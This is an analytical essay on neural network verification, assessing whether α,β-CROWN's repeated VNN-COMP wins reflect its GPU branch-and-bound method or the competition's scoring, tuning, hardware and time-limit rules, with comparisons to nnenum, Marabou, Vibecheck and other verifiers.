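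BICCOS, a later addition to α,β-CROWN, derives cuts from the search itself. For example, if the program has settled the case in which unit 1 is active and unit 2 is inactive, it can add the cut p₁ ≤ p₂, where each p is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. This excludes that combination from the rest of the search. An SMT-based verifier with clause learning would record nearly the same fact as a logical clause. The winning tool has therefore adopted part of what distinguished its rivals, which strengthens the case for the tool but makes it harder to credit its success to bound propagation alone.

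*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) added a way to shrink the region a subproblem has to cover. In the two-input example, a counterexample in the active half would need 2x − y + 1.5 ≤ 0. Since y is at most 1, x could be at most −0.25, and since x is at least −1, y would have to be at least −0.5. The split condition x ≥ y then confines both inputs to the interval from −0.5 to −0.25. On that small square, 2x − y + 1.5 is at least 0.75, so no counterexample exists, and this time the proof needs no multiplier.

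Clipping can reduce the number of subproblems far more than it reduces the running time. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists results for networks that control physical systems and must keep them stable. Plain α,β-CROWN examined 142 million subproblems in 115 seconds. With the most thorough form of clipping, it examined 5.3 million in 84 seconds. That is 27 times fewer subproblems, but each took about 20 times as long, so the total time fell by only 27%.

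The same thorough clipping slowed α,β-CROWN on networks that replace parts of database and other computer systems. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* lists 2,846 seconds with it and 1,581 without, even though it halved the number of subproblems. A lighter form of clipping took 1,194 seconds. On both benchmarks, clipping could make α,β-CROWN faster, but every version verified the same number of properties, 40 on the control networks and 194 on the computer-system networks.

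### Rivals that changed their design

Several teams that used other methods have moved towards GPU branch-and-bound, which we would not expect if it were only one team's speciality.

CORA grew out of reachability analysis, which computes all the states that a system such as a self-driving car could reach. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, where each point is a fixed centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Different units can share these numbers, which preserves some of the links between them. In the one-input example, the two units' inputs would be e and 2e for the same number e, whereas separate intervals would lose this link. In 2026 CORA split both inputs and neurons and repeatedly narrowed down the set of inputs that might be unsafe, all in batches on a GPU.

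PyRAT also uses zonotopes, but its developers come from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that calculates with sets containing every value a program could produce. They too now use the GPU to process batches and run branch-and-bound. NeuralSAT, the clause-learning tool that runs on a GPU machine, uses bounds on the network to rule out cases.

Four of the six new tools of 2026 (ACT, Agate, Bright and Vibecheck) use branch-and-bound with GPU computation. Bright's developers built directly on the techniques of Xu et al. and Wang et al.

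This convergence is some evidence for the method, because a team that switches has to rewrite much of its tool and may lose something valuable. PyRAT's developers, for example, promise protection against rounding errors only on a CPU. Teams that switch anyway presumably expect to solve more problems.

But the teams did not reach the design independently. The code for α,β-CROWN and the library that computes its bounds are public, and every team was preparing for the same competition and could see which tool kept winning. Copying a winner shows that developers believe in its method, or at least expect it to score well under the same rules.

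The design also does not guarantee a good result. Bright came seventh, and ACT came tenth, one place behind SuperSimple, which does not branch. Agate used simple interval bounds and would probably have scored modestly even without the bug that ruined its counterexamples.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN also gives a rough idea of what branching contributes, because both compute bounds with the same public library. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, each tool found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN verified 127 instances and SuperSimple verified none. On an easier benchmark proposed by the CORA team, SuperSimple solved 147 of 180 instances and α,β-CROWN solved only five more. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so slower computation may explain some of the CIFAR-100 gap, but the large difference was in proving properties, which is what branching is meant to do.

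### Vibecheck

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between Vibecheck and nnenum. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck and also work on nnenum, which they entered with Eli Pregerson in the same year. Both tools therefore come from the same research group, with the same knowledge of the competition. Vibecheck scored 97% of the winner's total, and nnenum scored 21%.

nnenum describes the set of possible outputs with linear constraints and calls a linear-programming solver to reason about it, starting with rough approximations and refining them when necessary. The group kept improving it in 2026, reducing its memory use on convolutional layers and adding some support for residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. It still ran without a GPU.

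Vibecheck was written from scratch. Wehbe and Bak call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI system, Claude Code, what they wanted and left most of the programming to it. Besides the techniques mentioned earlier, the tool uses zonotopes and the kind of set that nnenum uses. They describe its GPU branch-and-bound search as "(maybe new)" in Ladner and colleagues' report, so they seem unsure whether it repeats a published algorithm.

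The scores exaggerate how much better Vibecheck is than nnenum. nnenum's team entered it in only 12 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and it lost points for 58 wrong answers. Vibecheck correctly solved 3,108 instances and nnenum 1,378. They were almost equal on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with 186 and 183, and both solved all 62 instances about the remaining life of aircraft parts. Vibecheck did much better on other benchmarks that both tools entered. It solved 152 instances to nnenum's 22 on the CORA team's image classifiers, and 20 to nnenum's one on a set of image-generating networks.

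One reading of Vibecheck's results is that GPU branch-and-bound itself explains much of α,β-CROWN's performance. α,β-CROWN's developers have refined their tool since 2021. Vibecheck's two creators came close to it within two months, using the same design, an AI agent and mostly known techniques. Their tool also overtook PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which had been entered for years. If the design contributed little and α,β-CROWN won mainly through years of tuning and accumulated expertise, a newcomer using that design should not have come so close.

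The other reading is that Wehbe and Bak built the tool against public benchmarks. Of the 24 regular benchmarks, 23 had appeared in some form in 2025, and the organisers publish each tool's answers after every edition. An AI agent can run the tool on old instances, compare the output with the published answers, correct the code and repeat this many times a day. Bak also had particular knowledge of the competition, since he is one of its two general chairs and helped propose the image-generation benchmark. However, organisers often enter their own tools, and members of the CORA, NeuralSAT and NNV teams also co-wrote the 2026 report.

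Vibecheck also did well on new material, which suggests that it doesn't merely fit old benchmarks. The only wholly new benchmark in the regular track consisted of 60 difficult queries about image classifiers. Vibecheck solved 33 of them, far more than any other tool except the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 38. NeuralSAT solved 20 and PyRAT solved 16. Vibecheck's score of 86.8 points on this benchmark was below its average of about 95, so familiarity may have helped it a little on the others.

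The extended track results support the same conclusion. Four of the track's six benchmarks were available only in the file format introduced that year, and Vibecheck lost 26 of the 600 possible points. Even if it lost all 26 on those four benchmarks, it still averaged 93.5 out of 100 on them. All the teams could study the new benchmarks before the July deadline, so these were not surprise tests, but tuning is a normal part of the competition.

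The organisers recorded no wrong answers for Vibecheck, which is reassuring for a program written largely by an AI. This does not show that the tool is sound, because its 1,947 "unsat" answers came without proofs.

On balance, the Vibecheck result supports the method more than it supports the suspicion of overfitting. Claude had probably learned from the published papers, and perhaps from α,β-CROWN's code, so the result is not independent confirmation. It is also unclear how much of the improvement over nnenum came from GPU branch-and-bound and how much from the AI agent's work, the mixed integer solver or support for more kinds of network. Separating these effects would require giving the same agent two months to build the best possible verifier for the machine without a GPU.

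## The case that the competition's design produced the ranking

Many researchers take the ranking as settled. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for example, notes α,β-CROWN's competition wins from 2021 to 2025 and uses it because of its "clear superiority" over other verifiers.

α,β-CROWN scored the most points every year, but its method may not be the best, because points also depend on how many kinds of network a tool can read and how carefully its developers prepared for each benchmark. Its six wins are also not independent tests. The rules were similar each year and some of the benchmarks were the same, so anything that favoured the tool once probably favoured it again.

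### Broad support and tuning

The organisers concede part of this case in their review of the first three editions, where Brix and colleagues write that the final ranking is "biased towards tools that support all benchmarks". A tool that cannot read a benchmark's networks gets none of the 100 points available for that benchmark. A tool that matches the winner on half the benchmarks and skips the rest therefore finishes behind one that earns 60% of the winner's points on every benchmark.

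Brix and colleagues defend the rule because it encourages tools that are easy to apply to new problems, but they suspect it also puts off newcomers. In 2022, 18 teams registered and 11 submitted a tool, and the average entrant took part in 7.3 of the 13 benchmarks, one of which was unscored. The rule can also hurt GPU tools. ACT's developers list 14 benchmarks for 2026, which would limit the tool to 1,400 of the 2,400 regular-track points.

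This bias helps to explain why a specialist such as nnenum finishes low, but it cannot explain the order at the top. In 2025 α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and NNV all entered every regular benchmark, and they came first, second, third and fifth. Broad support may also be partly a merit of the method, because a bound-propagation tool mainly needs valid upper and lower linear bounds to handle a new operation, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

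Tuning is a more serious problem. The rules let teams tune their tools for each benchmark, and Brix and colleagues say that in practice teams could also do so for each network, because a tool can use a network's statistics to load settings its developers prepared for it. The organisers draw new instances for the final run, which stops teams from preparing for particular images but not for particular networks.

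Brix and colleagues add that some tools are so heavily optimised for one year's benchmarks that running them on another year's would not meaningfully measure progress. This is a large concession, because anyone verifying a new network is also likely to be using a tool on a problem it was not tuned for. Brix and colleagues suggested restricting tuning on some benchmarks, or generating random networks as well as random properties. Ladner and colleagues report that tool authors still supplied their own parameters in 2026.

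Tuning by hand also favours large teams. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's team had eight members, while CORA and PyRAT had three each and NeuralSAT had two. This advantage may be shrinking, since Vibecheck came second in 2026 with two people and an AI agent.

### Eight verifiers with default settings

The main independent comparison is *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024). It evaluates verifiers with their default settings, as a practitioner who downloaded them might run them.

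They collected 79 image classifiers from public repositories, 41 for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and 38 for CIFAR-10. For each network they took 100 images and posed a local robustness query with ε = 0.012, about three steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. They later repeated the test with nine values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04.

Five of the eight verifiers ran on a CPU: Marabou, nnenum, VeriNet, Neurify (which propagates symbolic intervals) and BaBSB, an early branch-and-bound program. The other three, BaDNB, β-CROWN and MN-BaB, used a GPU. Every run had a limit of one hour. Each CPU tool had a single core and 3 GB of memory, and each GPU tool had a whole Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

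König and colleagues measured what each tool adds to the others as well as how many instances it solves. One of their measures counts the instances that only one tool solved. Another is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages what a tool adds to a collection over every order in which the tools could join it. When the value is calculated from solved instances, each instance is worth one point, split equally among the tools that solved it.

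The table gives results for ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with 2,500 instances for each image collection. It compares each tool only with others in its group, CPU or GPU. "Alone" is the number of instances that only that tool in the group solved, and "share" is the tool's percentage of the group's Shapley points.

| Verifier | Machine | MNIST: solved | alone | share | CIFAR-10: solved | alone | share |
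|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 6% | 307 | 0 | 9% |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 16% | 400 | 0 | 12% |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 14% | 915 | 119 | 42% |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 31% | 76 | 8 | 3% |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 32% | 841 | 31 | 34% |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 19% | 2,332 | 250 | 45% |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 42% | 1,828 | 7 | 29% |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 39% | 1,639 | 20 | 26% |

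No tool led on both collections. β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, but on CIFAR-10 BaDNB solved 504 more than β-CROWN. The five CPU tools differed even more, with only 42 MNIST instances and no CIFAR-10 instances that all five could solve. König and colleagues conclude that the tools complement each other and that no single algorithm is best. König makes the same claim about the field as a whole in the first proposition attached to the 2025 thesis *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*.

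Combining tools brought modest gains, however. Running VeriNet and nnenum for half an hour each, instead of VeriNet alone for an hour, raised the number of solved MNIST instances from 1,799 to 1,817. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

Many of the differences between tools also had little to do with how well they search. On MNIST, BaDNB failed on 1,312 instances, all because of errors, such as unsupported network structures, rather than timeouts. β-CROWN failed on 253, only two of them because of timeouts. Almost all of β-CROWN's failures on CIFAR-10 were errors too, so BaDNB's lead there probably reflects which networks each program could process. The CIFAR-10 results are also weak evidence of how well the tools prove robustness, because about 96% of the instances that any GPU tool solved had a counterexample.

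König and colleagues ran the CPU tools through DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into each verifier's format, and every CPU tool returned at least 1,400 errors on the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances. DNNV's version of VeriNet was older than the standalone one. nnenum ran out of memory on 746 MNIST instances, but more memory did not help much, since it timed out on 667 with 30 GB.

These errors show that a tool can do much worse on networks its developers have not prepared for, which supports part of the sceptical case. But they are poor evidence for another part, that different search methods suit different queries, because a tool that crashes on a network never runs its search.

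Even with default settings, β-CROWN solved the most instances overall across the study's ReLU networks, networks with max-pooling layers, and networks with tanh or sigmoid activation functions. At ε = 0.012, it solved 5,863 of the 7,900 instances, and MN-BaB, the next best, solved 4,564. The winner's lead therefore does not depend entirely on tuning, although this comparison gave GPU tools far more expensive hardware.

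### The same comparison at equal cost

König and colleagues then adjusted for cost. They chose two Amazon cloud machines similar to their own hardware, one without a GPU at $0.0464 an hour and one with a GPU at $2.176. Since the second cost 46.9 times as much, they cut the GPU tools' time limit by that factor, from an hour to about 77 seconds. They call the result illustrative because it depends on many assumptions.

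The cut made little difference to β-CROWN on the ReLU networks. It still solved 2,245 instances on MNIST and 1,819 on CIFAR-10, a loss of 11 out of 4,075. BaDNB lost 132. On CIFAR-10, the CPU tools solved almost no instances that the GPU tools had missed.

VeriNet beat β-CROWN on MNIST networks with S-shaped activations, by 556 to 319 on tanh and 581 to 306 on sigmoid. All of β-CROWN's failures here were errors, so it lost because of gaps in its support for these networks, not because CPU search beat GPU search.

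Marabou's result matters more to the dispute about methods. Over all nine values of ε, it solved 9,457 of the 22,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks, half as many as β-CROWN's 18,907. Yet it accounted for 44% of the instances that only one of the eight tools solved, more than any other tool. When König and colleagues counted only "unsat" answers, this share rose to 61%, so Marabou's contribution lay mainly in proofs. At ε = 0.012, its share across all answers was only 6%. As ε grew, it improved relative to the other CPU tools, and for large values it matched or beat most of them.

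That 44% represents few instances. Marabou solved 784 instances that no other CPU tool solved, so the number that none of the other seven tools solved is at most 784, or 3.5% of the total. Some of these answers may also be wrong. König and colleagues counted every "sat" or "unsat" answer as a solution, so an unsound "unsat" would look like an instance that only one tool could solve. Marabou's later faults in the competition make this a real possibility, though they involved other networks and versions.

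The Shapley values for all eight tools together are unreliable, because they contradict the study's definition. VeriNet solved 1,799 of the 2,500 MNIST instances at ε = 0.012. If all eight tools had shared the credit for each of these instances, VeriNet's share would still be about 9%, but the published figure is 3%. The counts of solved instances do not have this problem.

### The 2022 results and what has changed since

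König and colleagues also analysed the 2022 competition instance by instance and found that the GPU tools hardly complemented one another. On fully connected networks, α,β-CROWN solved 448 instances, VeriNet 435 and MN-BaB 433. In the same order, the tools solved 312, 259 and 254 instances on convolutional and residual networks, and 191, 60 and 125 on the most complex networks. VeriNet and Marabou each solved a few convolutional and residual instances that α,β-CROWN did not. Marabou solved 122 instances in that group without a GPU, including 91 that no other CPU tool could solve.

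König and colleagues attribute the contrast between the competition's results and their own mainly to the choice of networks, since the competition used only 17 for local robustness and they used 79. Preparation is at least as plausible an explanation. Competition teams see the benchmarks in advance and can fix a program that cannot load a network, whereas König and colleagues left such failures in place. Separating the two explanations would require letting the developers prepare for all 79 networks and then repeating the test.

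König and colleagues submitted the study in January 2023, so it describes the tools as they were in about 2022. Of the eight verifiers, only nnenum and β-CROWN, as part of α,β-CROWN, still enter the competition. α,β-CROWN has since gained clipping, cuts from its own search, and better support for other activation functions. nnenum's developers have added some bound propagation and an option to use the commercial solver Gurobi. Marabou has had a major new version. The study did not include any of the tools that finished second to fourth in 2025 or 2026, so it provides no evidence of how they would do on unfamiliar networks.

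### How much the settings matter

A verifier can have dozens of settings, including its batch size, its rule for choosing splits and the point at which it hands a problem to another solver. Automated algorithm configuration uses a program to search for good values. SMAC, a widely used one, tries some settings, fits a statistical model that predicts how others would perform, and uses the model to choose what to try next.

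König, van Rijn and Hoos (2022), in *Speeding Up Neural Network Robustness Verification*, applied this approach to two verifiers that rely on a mixed integer solver. They searched for several solver configurations that worked well together, which reduced CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. The gain was smaller on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where König's thesis reports that tuning made Venus 2.97 times as fast on average.

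Bound propagation can be tuned too. CROWN bounds an S-shaped activation function with lines that touch the curve, and by default it finds the points of contact by binary search. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) used SMAC to choose the points instead and improved the average lower bound on the network's output by 25%.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos on the competition's winner, *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN*. A single setting can greatly change the tool's speed. In Wizwand's figures for networks that replace parts of computer systems, the most thorough clipping took more than twice as long as light clipping and verified no more properties.

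That example shows why a large gain in speed need not change a ranking. Without a speed bonus, faster settings earn points only when they bring an instance within its time limit. In König and colleagues' test, β-CROWN solved nearly as many ReLU instances with 1/47 of the time. Speed may matter more in the competition, because the organisers ask for benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Settings can also affect more than speed, for instance when the wrong choice makes a program run out of memory.

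NeuralSAT is the best evidence against the view that high rankings depend on tuning. Its developers say in Kaulen and colleagues' report that it works "out of the box" and that they ran it on the competition's benchmarks without tuning. It came second in 2025 with 89% of the possible points, ahead of PyRAT and NNV, whose teams adapt their methods to each benchmark. In 2026 it came fourth with 72%.

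So a tool can do very well without separate settings for each benchmark, but this doesn't show how much tuning adds to the winner's score. α,β-CROWN led NeuralSAT by an average of 8.5 points per benchmark in 2025 and 26 in 2026, and better bounds, broader support or tuning could all have contributed. NeuralSAT's developers could also see the public benchmarks while choosing its defaults, so "untuned" means only that it used the same settings for every benchmark. A fairer test would be to run each leading tool on the same benchmarks, once with its competition settings and once with its defaults.

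### Where the two positions part

Both sides can agree that α,β-CROWN is a very strong verifier and that preparation helps. They disagree about how far the ranking would change under other conditions, and the disagreement comes down to four points:

- Hardware and time. The competition offers machines at about the same hourly price and runs one instance at a time. König and colleagues point out that a CPU tool could instead work on a separate instance on every core, which might be more efficient. Defenders of the ranking can answer that β-CROWN kept nearly all its ReLU results when its time limit fell to 77 seconds.
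- Scoring. Giving every benchmark the same weight rewards general tools, which is what the organisers want. To a sceptic, the total mixes up how well a tool solves problems with how many kinds of network it can read, and the penalties for wrong answers add a further complication. If other reasonable ways of counting produced the same order, this objection would lose most of its force.
- Benchmark choice. The teams that compete also vote on the regular track, and many of its benchmarks are image classifiers. It is disputed whether α,β-CROWN would lead by as much on problems that outsiders chose, or on networks that do something other than classify images.
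- Queries that suit logical search. Marabou's MNIST results suggest that an SMT-based verifier can sometimes prove what GPU branch-and-bound cannot within the same budget. Sceptics need to show that such queries form a recognisable class, and that the answers are sound. Defenders need to explain why a method that rules out many cases at once should not win when the logical structure of a query is hard and the network is small.

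## Whether hardware prices and time limits favoured GPUs

The organisers base their claim of equal hardware on rental prices. In 2021 teams chose between two Amazon machines, one with 48 processor threads and no GPU, the other with a V100 GPU and only eight threads. In 2022 the organisers added the two machines that teams still choose between, one with 64 threads and no GPU, the other with 32 threads and an A10G GPU. (Amazon calls a thread a virtual core, and a physical core usually runs two threads.) *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of each of these machines at around three dollars an hour.

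### What three dollars an hour buys

Equal prices mean that an Amazon customer can rent either machine for about the same time on the same budget. The machines can still differ in arithmetic speed, memory and energy use. Rental prices also depend on demand for GPUs and Amazon's margin, so a laboratory that already owns a GPU, or a large server without one, faces a different trade-off.

The table divides each machine's resources by three dollars. The last two rows are rough theoretical peaks for the GPU, or for the CPU on the machine that has no GPU.

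| Per dollar of hourly price | 64 threads, no GPU | 32 threads, A10G | 8 threads, V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor threads | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Main memory | 85 GB | 43 GB | 20 GB |
| GPU memory | none | 8 GB | 5 GB |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.7 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion |
| 64-bit operations per second | 0.9 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

For large batches of bound calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, the A10G machine does about six times as much computation per dollar as the machine without a GPU. This advantage is real but not enormous, because if every split doubles the number of cases, six times as much computation allows two or three more levels of splitting.

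The GPU's value for money also depends partly on using 32-bit arithmetic and accepting its rounding errors. The A10G is slower than the 64 processor threads in 64-bit arithmetic. ERAN, which came joint third in 2021, used 64-bit numbers and extra operations to guard against rounding errors. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) estimates that this made ERAN's arithmetic up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

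An SMT-based verifier gains little from the A10G, because its branches soon need different steps. It needs processor threads, and can use many of them. Marabou divides a query into parts and works on them in parallel. In 2021 it also used some of its threads to run a mixed integer solver, while the rest ran Marabou's own procedure. For such a tool, the 64-thread machine is at best twice as fast as the A10G machine, which allows about one more level of splitting in the same time.

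The 2021 choice of machines was harder on tools that use both the CPU and the GPU. ERAN's developers reported that the V100 machine's weak CPU held back its GPU, and the α,β-CROWN team expected its mixed integer solver to do more on a stronger CPU. Several teams asked for a machine with a strong CPU and a GPU, and the A10G machine met that request. The change suited α,β-CROWN, but the tool had already won the competition on the earlier machines.

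### The tools that ran without a GPU

VeriNet is the best evidence that a tool without a GPU could compete. It is a branch-and-bound verifier from Imperial College London that propagates bounds through the network and passes the result to a linear-programming solver. In 2021 it scored 705.0 out of 800 points on the 48-thread machine and solved 536 scored instances, while α,β-CROWN scored 779.7 and solved 576.

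VeriNet also finished well ahead of OVAL, which ran branch-and-bound on a GPU and used β-CROWN for many of its bounds. This result is weak evidence about hardware, because OVAL could not handle residual networks or sigmoid units and lost 139 points to VeriNet on the two benchmarks that contained them. On the other six benchmarks, OVAL scored 545 points and VeriNet 529.

VeriNet's team moved to the A10G machine in 2022 and came third. By then a strong new competitor, MN-BaB, had entered and most of the benchmarks had changed, so the lower place doesn't mean the GPU failed to help.

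PyRAT came third both in 2025, without a GPU, and in 2026, with one, but its scores improved on the 16 benchmarks that were in the regular track in both years. Its total on these rose from 1,228.4 to 1,427.4 out of 1,600, or by about 12 points per benchmark, according to the scores published by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues. The 2026 track had eight more benchmarks, and PyRAT did badly on several of them.

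We might expect a gain of that size from a GPU, but PyRAT itself had also changed, the organisers had drawn new instances for many benchmarks, and each score depends on how well the best tool did. A tool's total can also change considerably without a change of machine. Both reports list the same code version and type of machine for NeuralSAT, yet its total on these 16 benchmarks fell from 1430.2 to 1300.4. In 2026, wrong answers reduced two of its benchmark scores to zero.

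nnenum stayed on machines without a GPU and fell from fourth place in 2022 to sixth in 2025 and eleventh in 2026. We can test whether the machine was to blame, because SuperSimple ran on the same type in 2026. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances and nnenum solved 87. The machine was clearly fast enough for these networks, so nnenum's trouble lay in its method or its code.

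The results on the CORA team's image classifiers support the same conclusion. nnenum and SuperSimple each proved 21 properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 25. nnenum fell far behind because it found only one counterexample, while SuperSimple, running on the same type of machine, found 126 with a PGD attack. A better attack would have helped nnenum much more than a GPU would have.

These examples do not show that the harder image classifiers can be verified without a GPU. SuperSimple proved no properties of the CIFAR-100 networks, and in 2026 no complete verifier attempted them on the machine without a GPU.

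### How time limits, start-up and restarts affect each method

Each benchmark has a nominal cap of six hours, so its proposer must choose between many instances and long time limits. The 1,080 safeNLP queries have a limit of 20 seconds each, the 200 CIFAR-100 queries have 100 seconds each, and the 18 VGGNet16 queries have an average limit of 20 minutes. Across the 2026 regular track, the average limit was 141 seconds.

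Two benchmarks exceeded the cap. One, whose networks approximate an aircraft-taxiing controller, allowed an average of 15 minutes per instance. The extra time mattered little there, as nine tools solved all 60 instances, including nnenum, which ran without a GPU. The other, a set of power-grid predictions, allowed an average of ten minutes, and no tool solved all 69 instances.

The time limits are short partly because of cost. At three dollars an hour, running a tool for all its allotted time on the regular track would cost about $400. With a limit of one day per instance, it could cost up to $243,000 per tool.

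A short time limit favours methods that start quickly and settle most queries with little computation. It disadvantages methods that need more time before they become effective, such as a mixed integer solver that tightens the bounds on many units before its main search. It may also disadvantage clause learning, because a solver must reach contradictions before it can learn from them. A short limit can also hold back GPU branch-and-bound, because a search that begins with one problem needs several rounds of splitting before it can fill a large batch.

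GPU tools also make use of long time limits. On the new benchmark of difficult image classifiers, three of α,β-CROWN's proofs took 181, 298 and 481 seconds. Under the CIFAR-100 benchmark's 100-second limit, it would have completed none of them. NeuralSAT needed 531 seconds for one of the same queries.

The organisers start each tool afresh for every instance, so counting start-up time would put GPU tools at a disadvantage. In 2026 nnenum needed 0.9 seconds to start, α,β-CROWN 5.6 and PyRAT 7.5. Without a correction, starting up would take PyRAT more than a third of a 20-second limit. The organisers therefore measure each tool's shortest run on trivial networks and allow for that time. Müller and colleagues justify this by noting that a real user would normally start the tool once and then check many properties.

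The correction for startup time is crude. In 2021 ERAN took 3.7 seconds to start on the CPU alone and 7.1 seconds with the GPU. It scored 581.1 points, just behind OVAL, when the shorter time was subtracted from every run, but 643.4, well ahead of OVAL, when the startup time subtracted matched the mode used. Bak and colleagues placed the two tools joint third.

A 3.4-second difference could matter so much because of the speed bonus. The fastest tool on an instance earned two extra points and the second fastest earned one, on top of the usual ten. The organisers counted any time under a second as one second, and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal.

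On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the bonus favoured tools without a GPU. nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of the 186 instances, but nnenum scored 100, VeriNet 97.0, OVAL 93.9 and α,β-CROWN 90.7. Marabou solved two fewer but scored 94.7, more than OVAL and α,β-CROWN.

Over the whole competition, the effects largely cancelled out. Scoring each tool only by the number of instances it solved, relative to the best tool on each benchmark, gives α,β-CROWN 800 points, VeriNet 731, ERAN 670 and OVAL 594. This leaves out the bonus and that year's rule that an easily found counterexample earned one point instead of ten. The order matches the corrected ranking, and α,β-CROWN's lead over VeriNet shrinks only from 75 points to 69. None of the four tools had any wrong answers that would complicate the count.

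Restarting has other drawbacks that the correction does not cover. A tool has to load and prepare the network again for each query, and it loses everything it computed for the last one. Brix and colleagues suggest giving tools a batch of properties at once, so that they could reuse parts of earlier proofs. An SMT-based verifier might keep some of the combinations it had ruled out, as long as they did not depend on the old property. A GPU tool could fill its batches with subproblems from several queries. A tool without a GPU could give each thread its own query, as König and colleagues proposed. It is hard to guess which of these tools would gain most.

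Brix and colleagues also point out that, because each instance has its own time limit, a tool loses nothing by working on a hopeless query until time runs out. A user with thousands of queries would want it to give up early and move on. A single time limit for the whole benchmark would reward tools that can predict which queries they are likely to solve.

### ACAS Xu under different limits

The effect of a time limit is clearest in the ACAS Xu queries, because they are old, small and the same from year to year. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. Today's limit is 116 seconds because 186 runs of that length take just under six hours.

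By 2021 that was already enough for almost everything, with or without a GPU. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 instances. nnenum proved all 139 true properties without a GPU, but it found only 44 of the 47 counterexamples and gave one wrong answer, which reduced its score to 90.3.

Since so many tools now finish in time, a longer limit would hardly change the scores, but a shorter one would. The organisers publish the time each tool took on each instance, minus its start-up time, so we can count how many of the 139 true properties each tool would have proved under other limits. The counts for nnenum and PyRAT at the shorter limits are approximate.

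| Tool | Machine | 1 second | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 116 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | no GPU | 80 | 90 | 120 | 133 | 139 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 13 | 130 | 136 | 139 | 139 |
| Vibecheck | GPU | 0 | 16 | 138 | 139 | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 137 | 139 |

With a limit of one second per query, nnenum would prove about six times as many properties as PyRAT, and Vibecheck would prove none. PyRAT would lead with a two-second limit, and Vibecheck with a ten-second limit. α,β-CROWN would also do much better with a few seconds than with one, since most of its proofs took between 1.4 and 2.5 seconds. However, it found all 47 counterexamples in about half a second or less each.

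Short time limits therefore did not favour GPUs on the easiest of these queries. nnenum proved many of them in a fifth of a second, before a GPU tool had properly started. On harder ones, nnenum was slower than the GPU tools. For one network, it needed 77.5 seconds to prove the first property, while Vibecheck needed 4.9 and PyRAT 1.9. PyRAT may not have used the GPU for this, because a tool on a GPU machine can still analyse such small networks on the CPU.

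NeuralSAT found many counterexamples in less than a tenth of a second but never finished a proof in under 11 seconds, even on queries that other tools proved almost at once. This suggests that it runs a fixed routine, perhaps a long search for counterexamples, before it can report a proof. With a ten-second limit it would have proved nothing, but that would be evidence about the routine rather than about clause learning.

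One query from the benchmark shows how much the programs themselves have changed. The query is whether the second property holds for a particular network, which it does. In 2021 nnenum proved this in 6.4 seconds without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN took 64.8 seconds with one. In 2026 nnenum took 67.9 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 3.9 seconds.

Both tools had newer machines by then, and nnenum's had 64 threads instead of 48, yet nnenum was ten times slower than before. Its developer had tuned some solver settings for ACAS Xu in 2021, and the later version may have lost that advantage, though the reports don't explain the slowdown. On this query, software changes mattered more than anything we could reasonably attribute to the extra threads. Anyone comparing tools across years, or even two tools in the same year, can easily mistake such changes for an effect of the hardware.

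### An experiment that would settle the point

The missing test is to run the same version of each tool on both machines. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and SuperSimple can all run with or without a GPU, so testing them could show how much the machine contributes when the method stays the same. Including Marabou and nnenum would allow a comparison with tools designed for CPUs. Each team should be able to choose separate settings for each machine, since a batch size that suits an A10G may not suit 64 CPU threads.

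To test limits from seconds to days, experimenters could give each query a day, record when the tool answers, and work out the results for any shorter limit from that one run. They would still need a few extra runs with short limits, because some tools adjust their work to the time available. In 2021, for example, α,β-CROWN used its mixed integer solver on as many units as the time allowed.

A sample of 200 queries would cost at most $14,400 per tool on each machine. It should include queries on small control networks as well as image classifiers, and enough of them should be too hard for the leading tools to solve in a few minutes. Ladner and colleagues have published the competition's evaluation platform, so a laboratory could also run the test on its own servers.

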